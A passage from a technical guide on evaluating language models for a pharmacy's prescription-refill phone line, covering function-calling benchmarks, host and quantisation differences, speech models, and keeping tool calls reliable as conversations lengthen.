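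The standings are less complete for BFCL, the function-calling test that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) presented in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. LLM Reference's *BFCL* tracked 56 model variants in October 2026, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5, but its top entry doesn't record who ran the test or with what software. LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* lists only eight models, led by three open-weight Qwen3.5 models. The version with 397 billion parameters scored 72.9%, the one with 122 billion scored 72.2%, and the one with 27 billion scored 68.5%, so the largest of the three scored only 4.4 points higher than the smallest, with about 15 times as many parameters.

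BFCL's overall score also gives little weight to recognising that no function fits, which the model on the prescription line must do on most turns. This ability counts for 10% of the score in the current version, while tasks such as web search and memory count for 40%. A model could make many false calls and still rank well, so the designer should look at the separate scores for multi-turn conversations and for cases that need no call.

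### One model on different hosts

A leaderboard score for an open-weight model comes from running it on a particular host or server. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* lists 24 companies that offer that model, and the pharmacy might get different results from each.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the official price, but speed, context length and error handling varied much more. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others responded slowly to nearly 5%. Some failed requests returned a success code with an empty body. On the prescription line, the backend could wrongly treat such a response as a turn in which the model made no function call. Several of the researchers work for a company that routes requests between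 hosts, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ.

An engineer's account on the vLLM blog shows how much the serving software can matter. Out of 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 produced only 218 valid calls on vLLM, while the service run by its developer, Moonshot AI, produced 1,286. After repairs, the count on vLLM rose to 1,007. The main fault was the missing marker at the start of the model's turn, described earlier, but there were three others that a staged conversation could easily meet:

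- When an earlier message contained a call and no speech, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template then printed that list into the context, brackets included. The prescription line makes many calls without speech, so its history would fill up with these fragments.
- Kimi K2 expects call ids in a format such as `functions.search:2`. If the history contained ids in another format, the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, and the parser threw away an otherwise valid call. The same thing could happen if the pharmacy replayed conversations recorded with a different model.
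- After the repairs, 24% of the calls were still invalid. Some of them were to functions that appeared in the history but not in the current request. Each state of the prescription line removes functions that the history still shows, which invites this error. Moonshot's service prevents it with constrained decoding, which the tested version of vLLM lacked for these calls.

A designer can test whether the serving software is at fault by changing only that software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) does this by running small models through five serving programs on one graphics card. Two of the programs use the same loaded copy of the model, so any difference between their results must come from how they handle prompts, default settings or output.

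### Moonshot's test for hosts

Moonshot AI was receiving complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls and found large differences between hosts. It published a test, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is schema accuracy, the share of a host's calls that fit their schemas. The other compares when the two services make calls:

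```text
precision = requests where both made a call / requests where the host did
recall    = requests where both made a call / requests where Moonshot did
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November:

| Host or serving software | Responses with a call | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
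| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Through Together, the model made calls at about the right times, but more than a quarter of them didn't fit the schema. Groq's calls all fit the schema but often came on different requests from Moonshot's. Judging by the Nebius figures, the model made a call there on only about 38% of the requests where it did through Moonshot. At that rate, it would miss about three of the prescription line's five due calls in a typical conversation. A host can also return too many calls. In the test of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Chutes returned calls for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot returned them for 1,958.

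When Moonshot tested its own service again, the average F1 was only 84%. If both runs made about 1,274 calls, they disagreed about whether to make a call on roughly 400 requests, or 10% of the test. The model's output is partly random, and many of the requests may have been borderline, so Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. F1 also measures agreement with Moonshot rather than correctness, and either service's calls could be wrong. Moonshot competes with these hosts, and some of them may have fixed their faults since the test.

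In 2026, Moonshot replaced this test with a broader one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings. The new test first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs the tool-call comparison along with tests of image input, long output and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

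The pharmacy can use existing tools and published results for part of this testing. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays Moonshot's tool-call requests against a host. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares hosts with its own copy of the official weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* bases a third of the score on 500 BFCL tasks, each run three times. A host can match the reference on this index and still mishandle a conversation whose functions change from state to state, so the pharmacy also needs its own test.

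### Weights stored with fewer bits

Many hosts save memory and time through quantisation, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Jang, Yang and colleagues tested the effect on τ²-bench, running 456 conversations for each model, domain and precision. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), they report no significant change in task success for any model. The individual function calls were a different matter. These are three of the results for telecom support, at 16 bits and then at 4:

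| Model | Tasks completed | Calls to functions outside the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% → 65.4% | 19.5% → 38.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.2% → 96.3% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% → 96.9% | 0.4% → 0.5% |

Gemma's share of invalid function calls doubled, but the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered before reaching that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap in success rate between the two precisions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. Ten failures would be too many on the prescription line, because each one leaves the caller waiting. The pharmacy should therefore count rejected function calls as well as completed orders.

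Quantisation created almost no new kinds of error. In the most affected case, only 0.18% of the invalid calls at 4 bits named a function that the model hadn't already called by mistake at 16 bits. Quantisation mostly amplified existing errors, so it has little to amplify in a model that rarely makes them. However, the smaller Gemma model had the same tendency to make these errors and showed no significant increase. Storing the weights with 8 bits caused no significant damage in any test.

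These findings may not carry over to another prompt or parser. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two older models recovered from temporary tool failures on 20 tasks. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version. When Hu rescored the same logs with a stricter parser, the 8-bit version scored 15 points lower than the 4-bit version because it broke the output format more often. A designer has to test the combination of precision, prompt and parser that the line will use.

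### A randomised comparison at Funnel

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026), a post by Armin Catovic on his blog armincat, describes a trial of an open-weight model at Funnel, a marketing-data company. Funnel tested the model in its internal agent, which answers questions from company data and had faults of its own. It randomly assigned each new task to the open-weight GLM-5.2 or to Claude Opus 4.8, and used the same model for all follow-up questions in that task.

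| Average | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request to the model | 7.8 s | 18.1 s |
| Tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |

GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast but took 14% longer to finish its tasks. The post doesn't break down the extra time, but some of it probably went to running the additional queries.

GLM-5.2 ran the same query 113 times in one task and 254 times in another. In one of these tasks, it was trying to get more data from a tool that shows only the first 20 rows. Every call succeeded, so the results contained no signal to stop.

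Catovic puts much of the blame on Funnel's own software. Some saved instructions named tables and fields that didn't exist, the tools' descriptions were ambiguous, and no code limited repeated calls. These faults had stayed hidden because Claude Opus 4.8 worked around most of them. Catovic recommends making clear whether a result is a preview or complete, limiting repeated calls, and measuring whole tasks instead of single responses. Funnel later said GLM-5.2 was working well, and the company now uses GLM-5.3.

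Random assignment makes the comparison fairer than a before-and-after test, because neither model was deliberately given easier tasks. But the post doesn't include the number of tasks or how often each model answered correctly, so it can't show which was more reliable. As in the post, a new model on the prescription line may reveal problems that the old one worked around. If `list_prescriptions` returned only the first five medicines, for example, one model might ask the caller for the drug's name, while another might call the function repeatedly.

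### Models that work directly with speech

All the models so far read text from a separate speech recogniser. Speech-to-speech models take in the caller's audio and produce spoken replies themselves. Daily tested six of them with recordings of the same 30 user messages, and kwindla gives these results:

| Model | Weights | Turns with correct tool use, out of 300 | Median delay without a call | Mean delay with a call |
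|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox 0.7 | Open | 293 | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | Proprietary | 282 | 1.2 s | 2.3 s |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Proprietary | 278 | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| GPT Realtime | Proprietary | 271 | 1.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Grok Realtime | Proprietary | 267 | 1.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Gemini Live | Proprietary | 258 | 2.6 s | 4.1 s |

Ultravox, the open-weight model, led the group but still made more tool errors than the best text models. Open-weight audio models also tend to lose accuracy faster as a conversation grows. On turns with a function call, nearly every model exceeded Daily's 1.5-second limit, measured from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply.

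Gemini Live also failed to reply properly on 22 of the 300 turns. At the time, Nova 2 Sonic disconnected after eight minutes, and Grok's sessions often reached a state they couldn't recover from. Some speech models also tended not to respond to very short messages, so Daily made all of its recordings long enough to get a reply. The pharmacy can't rely on long messages, because the most important thing a caller says may be "yes".

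Several speech models also can't switch instructions and functions mid-session, which is a problem for a staged conversation. With these models, the designer would have to supply the instructions and functions for every stage at the start and rely on the backend's state check to refuse calls that come too soon. A text model with separate speech software is the simpler choice for the prescription line.

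### Testing a replacement model

The pharmacy can use the same procedure whether the new model is proprietary or open-weight:

1. Record the exact version of the model, the host, the number of bits per weight, the template, the parser, and the reasoning and sampling settings. If one of these changes later, repeat the tests.

2. Check the connection before judging the model. In each state, send a request on which a call is obviously due and read the raw output. Include histories recorded with the old model, to see whether its call ids or empty messages cause trouble. Also make a request fail on purpose and check that the backend recognises the error.

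3. Replay labelled turns with both models, giving each the same correct history, and calculate recall and the false-call rate for every function. Then look at the turns where only one model was right. Suppose that on 600 different turns the new model alone is right 14 times and the old model alone 6 times. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so this isn't yet good evidence that the new model is better.

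4. Adjust the instructions for the new model, since the old ones may contain fixes for the old model's habits. Test the result on turns that played no part in the adjustments.

5. Run whole conversations with simulated callers, several times each, and calculate pass^k. Count rejected and repeated calls too, and work out how many conversations would still succeed if the backend allowed only one rejection.

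6. Measure the time from the end of the caller's speech to the first word of the reply, at busy hours and with reasoning set as it will be in use. Report the slowest 5% as well as the median, and keep turns with a call separate.

7. Assign a small random share of real callers to the new model, with all the backend's checks switched on, and keep each caller on one model until the call ends. Compare the share of correct orders, the number of calls that staff had to take over and the time each call took.

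8. Keep the old model available after the switch. Replay a small set of labelled turns every day, because a host can change its software without telling its customers.

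## Keeping calls reliable as the conversation grows

An average over a whole conversation can hide a decline within it. Daily's benchmark runs for 30 turns, but its scores add all the turns together, so a model that failed only near the end could score the same as one whose failures were spread across the conversation. This matters for the prescription line, where the most important call, `submit_refill`, comes late.

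At least four things grow in a long conversation, and each can grow without the others:

| What grows | Example from the prescription line |
|---|---|
| Text | `list_prescriptions` returns 40 entries instead of two |
| Turns | The caller asks six questions about her tablets |
| Active instructions | She asks the line to speak in short sentences, then to avoid brand names |
| Changes of mind | She picks lisinopril, considers metformin and goes back to lisinopril |

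These problems need different remedies. For example, shortening a tool result won't help a model that confuses a rejected medicine with the chosen one. Most research on long conversations scores the wording of replies or a final answer instead of function calls, so it applies only indirectly to a staged conversation.

### More text

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested function calls directly by hiding the right function among irrelevant ones and lengthening the list from about 49 functions (8,000 tokens) to 741 (120,000 tokens). On the simplest tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 94% to 76%, depending on the length of the list and the position of the right function. Llama-3.1-70B's ranged from 93% to 22%. Both models are old. The prescription line offers at most four functions at a time, so the result matters mainly to designers who put every function in one prompt.

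A second test measured how accurately models answered questions about a tool's result, rather than how reliably they made calls. As the result grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 74% to 35%.

The third test is the closest to a staged conversation. A detail such as an office address appeared at the start, either in the user's message or in a tool result, and a much later function call needed it. The table gives the share of correct calls in conversations of 10,000 and then 80,000 tokens:

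| Model | Detail from the user | Detail from a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% → 99% | 38% → 19% |
| BitAgent-8B | 49% → 28% | 87% → 32% |
| ToolACE-8B | 24% → 10% | 91% → 29% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 15% → 5% | 82% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% → 24% | 22% → 10% |

Llama-3.1-70B used a detail from the user just as well after 80,000 tokens, so length does not always cause a decline. But every model did worse when the detail came from an old tool result. On the prescription line, the caller gives her date of birth herself, but the id `rx_2` comes from a `list_prescriptions` result. To help the model use the right id, the backend can list the current ids and medicine names in the schema of `select_prescription`, so the model doesn't have to find them in the history.

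A phone call contains much less text than these conversations. Ten minutes of talk at 150 words a minute is about 2,000 tokens. If a call's context grows much larger than that, most of the extra text comes from instructions, schemas and tool results, which the designer can shorten.

### More turns

Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, tested how well voice models continue a procedure after the user interrupts. They wrote 45 conversations with 428 interruptions, in areas such as healthcare and telecoms. Each conversation follows an ordered set of stages. At each interruption, each model received the instructions and the conversation so far, then wrote its next reply. A language model judged whether that reply or GPT-4o Audio's did more to advance the task.

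Salimi and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each model, which estimates how the odds of winning change with each turn. The average slope was −0.053 per turn for the 10 open-weight configurations and −0.016 for the 16 proprietary ones. For a model that starts with a 90% chance of success, 20 turns at these slopes would have the following effect:

```text
odds = p / (1 − p)
odds after n turns = starting odds × e^(slope × n)

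starting odds:   0.90 / 0.10 = 9
open-weight:     9 × e^(−0.053 × 20) = 3.12   →  3.12 / 4.12 ≈ 76%
proprietary:     9 × e^(−0.016 × 20) = 6.54   →  6.54 / 7.54 ≈ 87%
```

This is only an illustration, because the most successful model beat GPT-4o Audio in just 73% of cases. How much a given slope matters also depends on the starting point. From 50%, the same 20 turns would leave 26% and 42%.

More importantly, the outcome is task fulfilment, not call accuracy, and the models made no function calls. The outcome is also measured relative to GPT-4o Audio's replies, so if those got worse over the conversation too, the other models' replies declined more than the slopes suggest. Only 49 of the interruptions came as late as turns 15 to 19, and none came later.

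The gap between open-weight and proprietary models may have little to do with the weights being open. The open-weight models were fairly small, with at most about 30 billion parameters, and worked directly with audio. When nine of the ten configurations read transcripts instead, their win rate rose by about eight percentage points, so some of their difficulty was in understanding speech. Salimi and colleagues could not separate the effects of training data, size and audio. GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2 showed no decline, so decline is not inevitable. The models also had the whole procedure in one prompt, whereas the prescription line replaces its instructions in every state.

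When the user only said something like "mm-hm", the model should have carried on from where it stopped, but OpenAI's models did so in only 7% to 31% of cases. They often started the sentence again, thanked the user for listening or said something new. This matters on phone calls of any length. If a caller says "mm-hm" while the model is reading back her order, the model might also take it as a yes, so the backend should ignore any agreement that comes before the read-back has finished playing.

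In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra talk separately from other ways a conversation grows. They split each of 414 tasks across several user messages, then made a second version with two added messages that asked about a requirement without changing it. The right answer stayed the same, but average accuracy across eight models fell from 55.4% to 51.0%.

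A quarter of these tasks, 104 in all, end in function calls. On these, the eight models' average score fell from 45.6% to 41.5%, and every model did worse. In another test, of four models, adding four clarifications to each conversation lowered accuracy by 8.1 points across all types of task. Questions like "Is that the small white tablet?" may therefore make a later call less reliable even though they don't change the task.

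Accuracy on function calls was low even without the extra questions. When the user gave the whole task in one message, the same models averaged 94.8%. The drop to 45.6% probably overstates the risk for the prescription line, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final response, which had to contain every call. One task, for example, required three separate calls to calculate the areas of three gardens. The prescription line collects one thing per state and stores it immediately, so the model never has to assemble the whole order at the end.

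### More instructions

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 11 models, ten of them open-weight, followed standing instructions, such as "don't use any pronouns", over 50 turns. The instructions came from real conversations, and a reply counted as correct only if it followed every active instruction. The study did not test function calls.

| How the instructions arrived | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
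|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% |

The number of instructions partly explains the last figure, since a model that obeys each one 90% of the time will obey three independent ones together only 73% of the time. But even with three instructions active in both conditions, the models did worse if they had received them one at a time.

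A staged conversation can easily recreate the harder condition if the backend adds each state's instructions to the history without removing the old ones. By the confirm state, the model's context still contains the instructions to greet the caller, check her identity and find out which medicine she needs.

Models often break instructions that they can still repeat. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models one standing rule each and tested whether later replies followed it. After each failure, they used a copy of the same conversation to ask the model what the rule was. The model could state the rule in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it.

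In the main test, the average success rate barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. A small follow-up tested three models up to turn 50. Between turns 12 and 50, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 100% to 95%, GPT-5.4 from 96% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 54% to 32.5%. In a second follow-up, which left out Gemini and used different rules, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50, so its decline in the first follow-up may depend on which rules were tested. Neither study of standing instructions measured how often a model would miss a function call, but failing to apply a known rule resembles missing an `identity_confirmed` call. The model may be able to state that a verified caller should move on and still not make the call.

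### Changes of mind

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user proposes changing a requirement. Average accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the user suggested a change and then rejected it, and by 5.6 points when the user accepted the change. Accuracy on the function-call tasks fell less, from 45.6% to 40.9% after a rejection and to 41.8% after an acceptance.

The new errors suggest that models sometimes use a value the user has already rejected or replaced. After a rejected proposal, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected value. After an accepted one, 31% contained the value it had replaced. On the prescription line, a caller might say, "Should I get the metformin instead? No, stick with the lisinopril," and the model might then call `select_prescription` with the id for metformin. Accuracy fell further when users wavered repeatedly. After four rejected proposals, it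 was 20.8 points lower than with none.

Moving to a different task can be harder still. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned ordinary test problems into conversations in which the user revealed details gradually, revised them or switched to a related task. They scored the final answer, not function calls. GPT-5.5 wrote correct database queries for 80% of the problems when each came in a single message. Its accuracy was 76% when details arrived gradually, 77% when the user revised some of them and 65% when the user switched tasks.

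Some of these errors happened because the models lost track of what the user wanted. On a set of maths problems, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn to state the user's current aim. Its answer was right at least 96% of the time when the user only added or revised details, 89% of the time after one change of task and 82% after two. The models' final answers were also worse when the user added or revised details after a switch than when the problem ended there. A caller who moves from her refill to a question about opening hours and then to another medicine also changes task twice.

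### Why the calls get worse

Four explanations are common, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A model may use information less well when that information is far back in the context. Kate and colleagues tested this with function calls by moving the right function within a list of 120,000 tokens. On one set of tasks, ToolACE-8B's accuracy ranged from 13% to 49% depending on the function's position. Several models did better when the function was near the end, while Granite-3.1-8B did worst when it was in the middle.

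*Accumulated instructions.* Canaverde and colleagues tested this explanation on standing instructions, and their results support it. None of these studies shows that it applies equally to function calls.

*Old tool results.* Tool results that no longer matter may distract a model. Tack and colleagues suggest this because some coding agents used all 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly on searching. GPT-5.1 fell from solving 72% of the programming problems to solving none. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not test whether removing the old results helped the agents recover. The tests with rejected proposals are better evidence that text that no longer applies can mislead a model, though that text came from users.

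If the last 15 replies contain no function call, the model may imitate them and reply without one again. This is plausible because a model continues the text in its context. The earlier report of Kimi K2 calling functions that appeared only in the history also suggests that models copy old turns. None of the studies of long conversations tests this idea directly.

A designer could test whether imitation of earlier turns causes missed calls by comparing two histories of equal length. In one, each of the ten turns before a due call would include a call to `stay_in_state`. In the other, the model would give the same answers as ordinary text. If the model missed more calls with the second history, imitation would be a likely cause. But the first history could also lead the model to keep calling `stay_in_state` when a different call is due, so the designer would have to count those errors too.

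In most of the failures Zhu and Yuan found, the model had the relevant information available but did not act on it. Their recall test is evidence that lost information is not the main problem, so a longer context window or a better search through the history would probably not prevent most of these failures.

### New instructions and functions in each state

Changing the instructions and functions at every transition, as the state table already requires, gives the model less text to process and fewer rules to follow. The most direct evidence comes from Canaverde and colleagues, who found that replacing an old instruction with a new one returned average accuracy to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start, so the benefit is temporary, which is a reason to keep each state short.

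The benefit depends on the new instructions actually replacing the old ones. In the experiment, the user explicitly withdrew the old instruction. If a backend leaves old instructions in the history, it should state in the new ones that they replace all earlier instructions.

The drawback appears when a caller returns to something from an earlier state. Suppose Ana Ruiz begins with "I need my lisinopril, and the metformin if there's any left." Over the next 20 turns, the line verifies her identity, answers questions about side effects and orders the lisinopril. Then she asks, "And the other one?" The conversation is in the confirm state, so the model can't call `list_prescriptions` or `select_prescription`. It first has to call `change_prescription`, and the instructions for the confirm state must make clear that it should do this when a caller asks for a second medicine. Otherwise, the model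 may call `finish_call` because an order is already on record.

### Keeping, summarising or dropping the history

To answer Ana, the model also has to know what "the other one" means. Whether it does depends on what the backend does with the history at each transition. Pipecat Flows has context strategies for the main choices, which are to append the new state's messages to the existing history (the default), reset the history, or reset it and add a summary.

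| What the model receives | What it can do with "And the other one?" | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Find the metformin 20 turns back | Nothing, but it also reads every old result and rejected idea |
| A summary and the current state's messages | Find the metformin if the summary includes it | Details that the summary omits |
| Only the current state's messages | Ask her which medicine she means | Everything she said earlier |
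| The current state's messages and a record of open requests | Find the metformin in the record | Anything that no function recorded |

Keeping everything is reasonable for a short call, because there is little spoken text and discarding some of it could make the caller repeat herself. The studies of extra talk and rejected proposals suggest that keeping everything becomes riskier as she asks more questions and changes her mind.

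A summary usually requires another model request, which adds a pause unless the backend prepares it while the caller is speaking. It can also make an error permanent. If the summary says that Ana wanted "lisinopril or metformin", the model can no longer check her original words. The summary prompt should therefore ask for open requests, choices she has rejected and anything she asked the line to remember. Decisions already in the backend's records, such as her verified identity, should come from there instead of the summary.

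Dropping the history works best after a state whose useful output the backend has stored. Once the line has verified Ana, the model no longer needs the turns where she spelled her surname. But she asked for metformin during the greeting, so dropping the greeting also deletes that request. The backend should remove each function call together with its result, since a call without a result leaves the history malformed.

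The approach in the last row of the table avoids most of these losses, but the system needs a way to create the record. The designer could give `start_refill` an argument that lists every medicine the caller names. If callers often mention another request later, a data function such as `note_request` could be available in every state. The model may fail to make that call too, so the backend should save the full transcript even if it no longer sends the transcript to the model. The backend can then search it when a caller refers to something missing from the record.

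### Restating the current state

The backend can also tell the model on every turn where the conversation stands. For Ana's question, the message might be:

```text
Current state: confirm
Verified patient: Ana Ruiz
Last order: lisinopril 10 mg, 30 tablets, placed
Open requests: metformin
To handle an open request, call change_prescription.
```

Tack and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder with GPT-5.5. A general instruction to review the earlier conversation helped somewhat. Restating everything the user currently wanted helped more, raising accuracy after changes of task from 65% to 75%, but the model still scored higher (80%) when it received the problem in one message. The restatement was perfect because the benchmark already had the correct description of the user's aim, whereas a backend's records will sometimes be incomplete.

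Zhu and Yuan report that restating the active rule on every turn recovered 62% of lost compliance, with 13% more tokens and 8% more delay. The 62% may be a share of what their full three-part method recovered, not of all lost compliance, because the shares for the three parts add up to 100% even though the full method still left Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.4% compliance. Either way, restating the rule helped more than either of the other two parts.

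Restating an outdated rule can be worse than restating nothing. Zhu and Yuan ran 35 conversations in which the user changed or withdrew a rule. When models had only the conversation history, they followed the old rule in one conversation. When the software kept restating the old rule, they followed it in 26 (74.3%). When the software restated the new rule, they never followed the old one.

The same thing could happen if Ana said, "Actually, forget the metformin, I've got plenty." If her request stayed on the open list, the model would probably bring it up again, so the function that records requests also has to let the model remove them.

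The backend should generate the message from its records just before each model request and include only the latest copy. If it left a copy in the history every turn, the context would contain 20 versions of the state after 20 turns, most of them out of date. Placing the message near the end of the context also suits models that use recent text better than earlier text. This placement leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the model's host may be able to reuse its processing of that text.

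### Checking replies against a list of active rules

A list of rules, or ledger, is most useful when software checks the model's output against it. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested this on 816 scheduling, seating and logic puzzles. The user added one to three conditions on each turn, and the model had to give a complete solution that met every condition so far. The test didn't use function calls. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth. Turns and conditions increased together, so the experiment can't show which caused the fall.

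Giving the model a ledger of the conditions did not reliably improve accuracy, which fell by 3.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for gpt-oss-120b. But when a program checked each solution against the ledger and let the model retry up to twice, accuracy rose for all four models, by 1.8 to 15.0 points over the best method without this repair step. The gain was smallest for the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, which may have had trouble using the feedback.

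Even then, the best model got only 69% of turns right. In at least 98% of the remaining errors, the ledger was consistent but the model's solution broke one of the ledger's conditions. The program therefore also has to compare the model's answer with the ledger, because a consistency check alone would not have caught these errors.

On the prescription line, the checks on each call and the check for missed calls already do this for the state, the chosen medicine and the order. The designer can extend them to open requests. If metformin were still on the list when the model called `finish_call`, the backend would reject the call and return an instruction to ask Ana about it. This keeps her request from being missed even if the model has lost track of her first sentence, but only if an earlier call recorded the request.

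Preferences about speech are harder to enforce. Code can check whether a reply is short, but it needs a list of names to detect a brand name, and it can't easily judge whether an explanation is simple enough. Checking and retries also made the models in Zhu and Yuan's test take 1.3 to 2.1 times as long to respond. GPT-5.4's average was already above Daily's target of 1.5 seconds, and it rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. On the telephone, retries therefore make most sense for function calls and claims where a mistake could do harm, such as a wrong order.

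### Training a model to follow the current request

A pharmacy that runs an open-weight model can also train it on long conversations. Chen and colleagues did this with two copies of the same model. The first copy received a single message with only the requirements still in effect. The second received the full conversation, including rejected and replaced requirements, and learned to match the first copy's probabilities for each token of the answer. After training, only the second copy is needed, and it requires no extra text or checks.

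Across four small models, this training raised accuracy on the function-call tasks by an average of 21.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those tasks rose from 47.1% to 65.4% when the user proposed no change, but fell from 38.5% to 31.7% after a rejected proposal. A designer who trains a model this way should test each kind of conversation separately and include calls that need information from earlier turns.

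### Testing calls at different depths

To find out whether the line becomes less reliable in longer conversations, the designer can score the same labelled turn after different numbers of earlier turns. For example, the caller could choose lisinopril at turn 5, 15 or 30, with her words, the state and the correct function call kept the same. Comparing early and late turns from real conversations would be misleading, because late turns involve different functions and difficult callers tend to have longer conversations.

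The designer should then lengthen the history in one way at a time:

- To add text, return a longer list of prescriptions.
- To add turns, insert questions that change nothing.
- To add instructions, have the caller state preferences about how the line should speak.
- To add changes of mind, have her consider other medicines and reject them.

Adding turns always adds some text, so the comparison should include a version with the same amount of text in fewer turns. If the comparison shows that longer tool results cause missed calls, the backend should shorten those results. If it shows that rejected medicines cause wrong arguments, restating the current choice is a better first step.

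Detecting a small decline takes a large test. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 98% to 95%, the designer would need about 580 different due calls at each depth if the two groups were independent. Using the same turns at both depths may reduce that number. Repeating the test with each remedy switched on is also worthwhile, because a summary or an extra instruction could introduce new errors.

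If recall drops sharply after a certain number of turns, the backend can act before a conversation gets that far. At turn 20, say, it could replace the history with the current state's messages and the record of open requests. If the caller's aim is still unclear after that, the backend can transfer her to a member of staff, with the transcript, so she doesn't have to start again.
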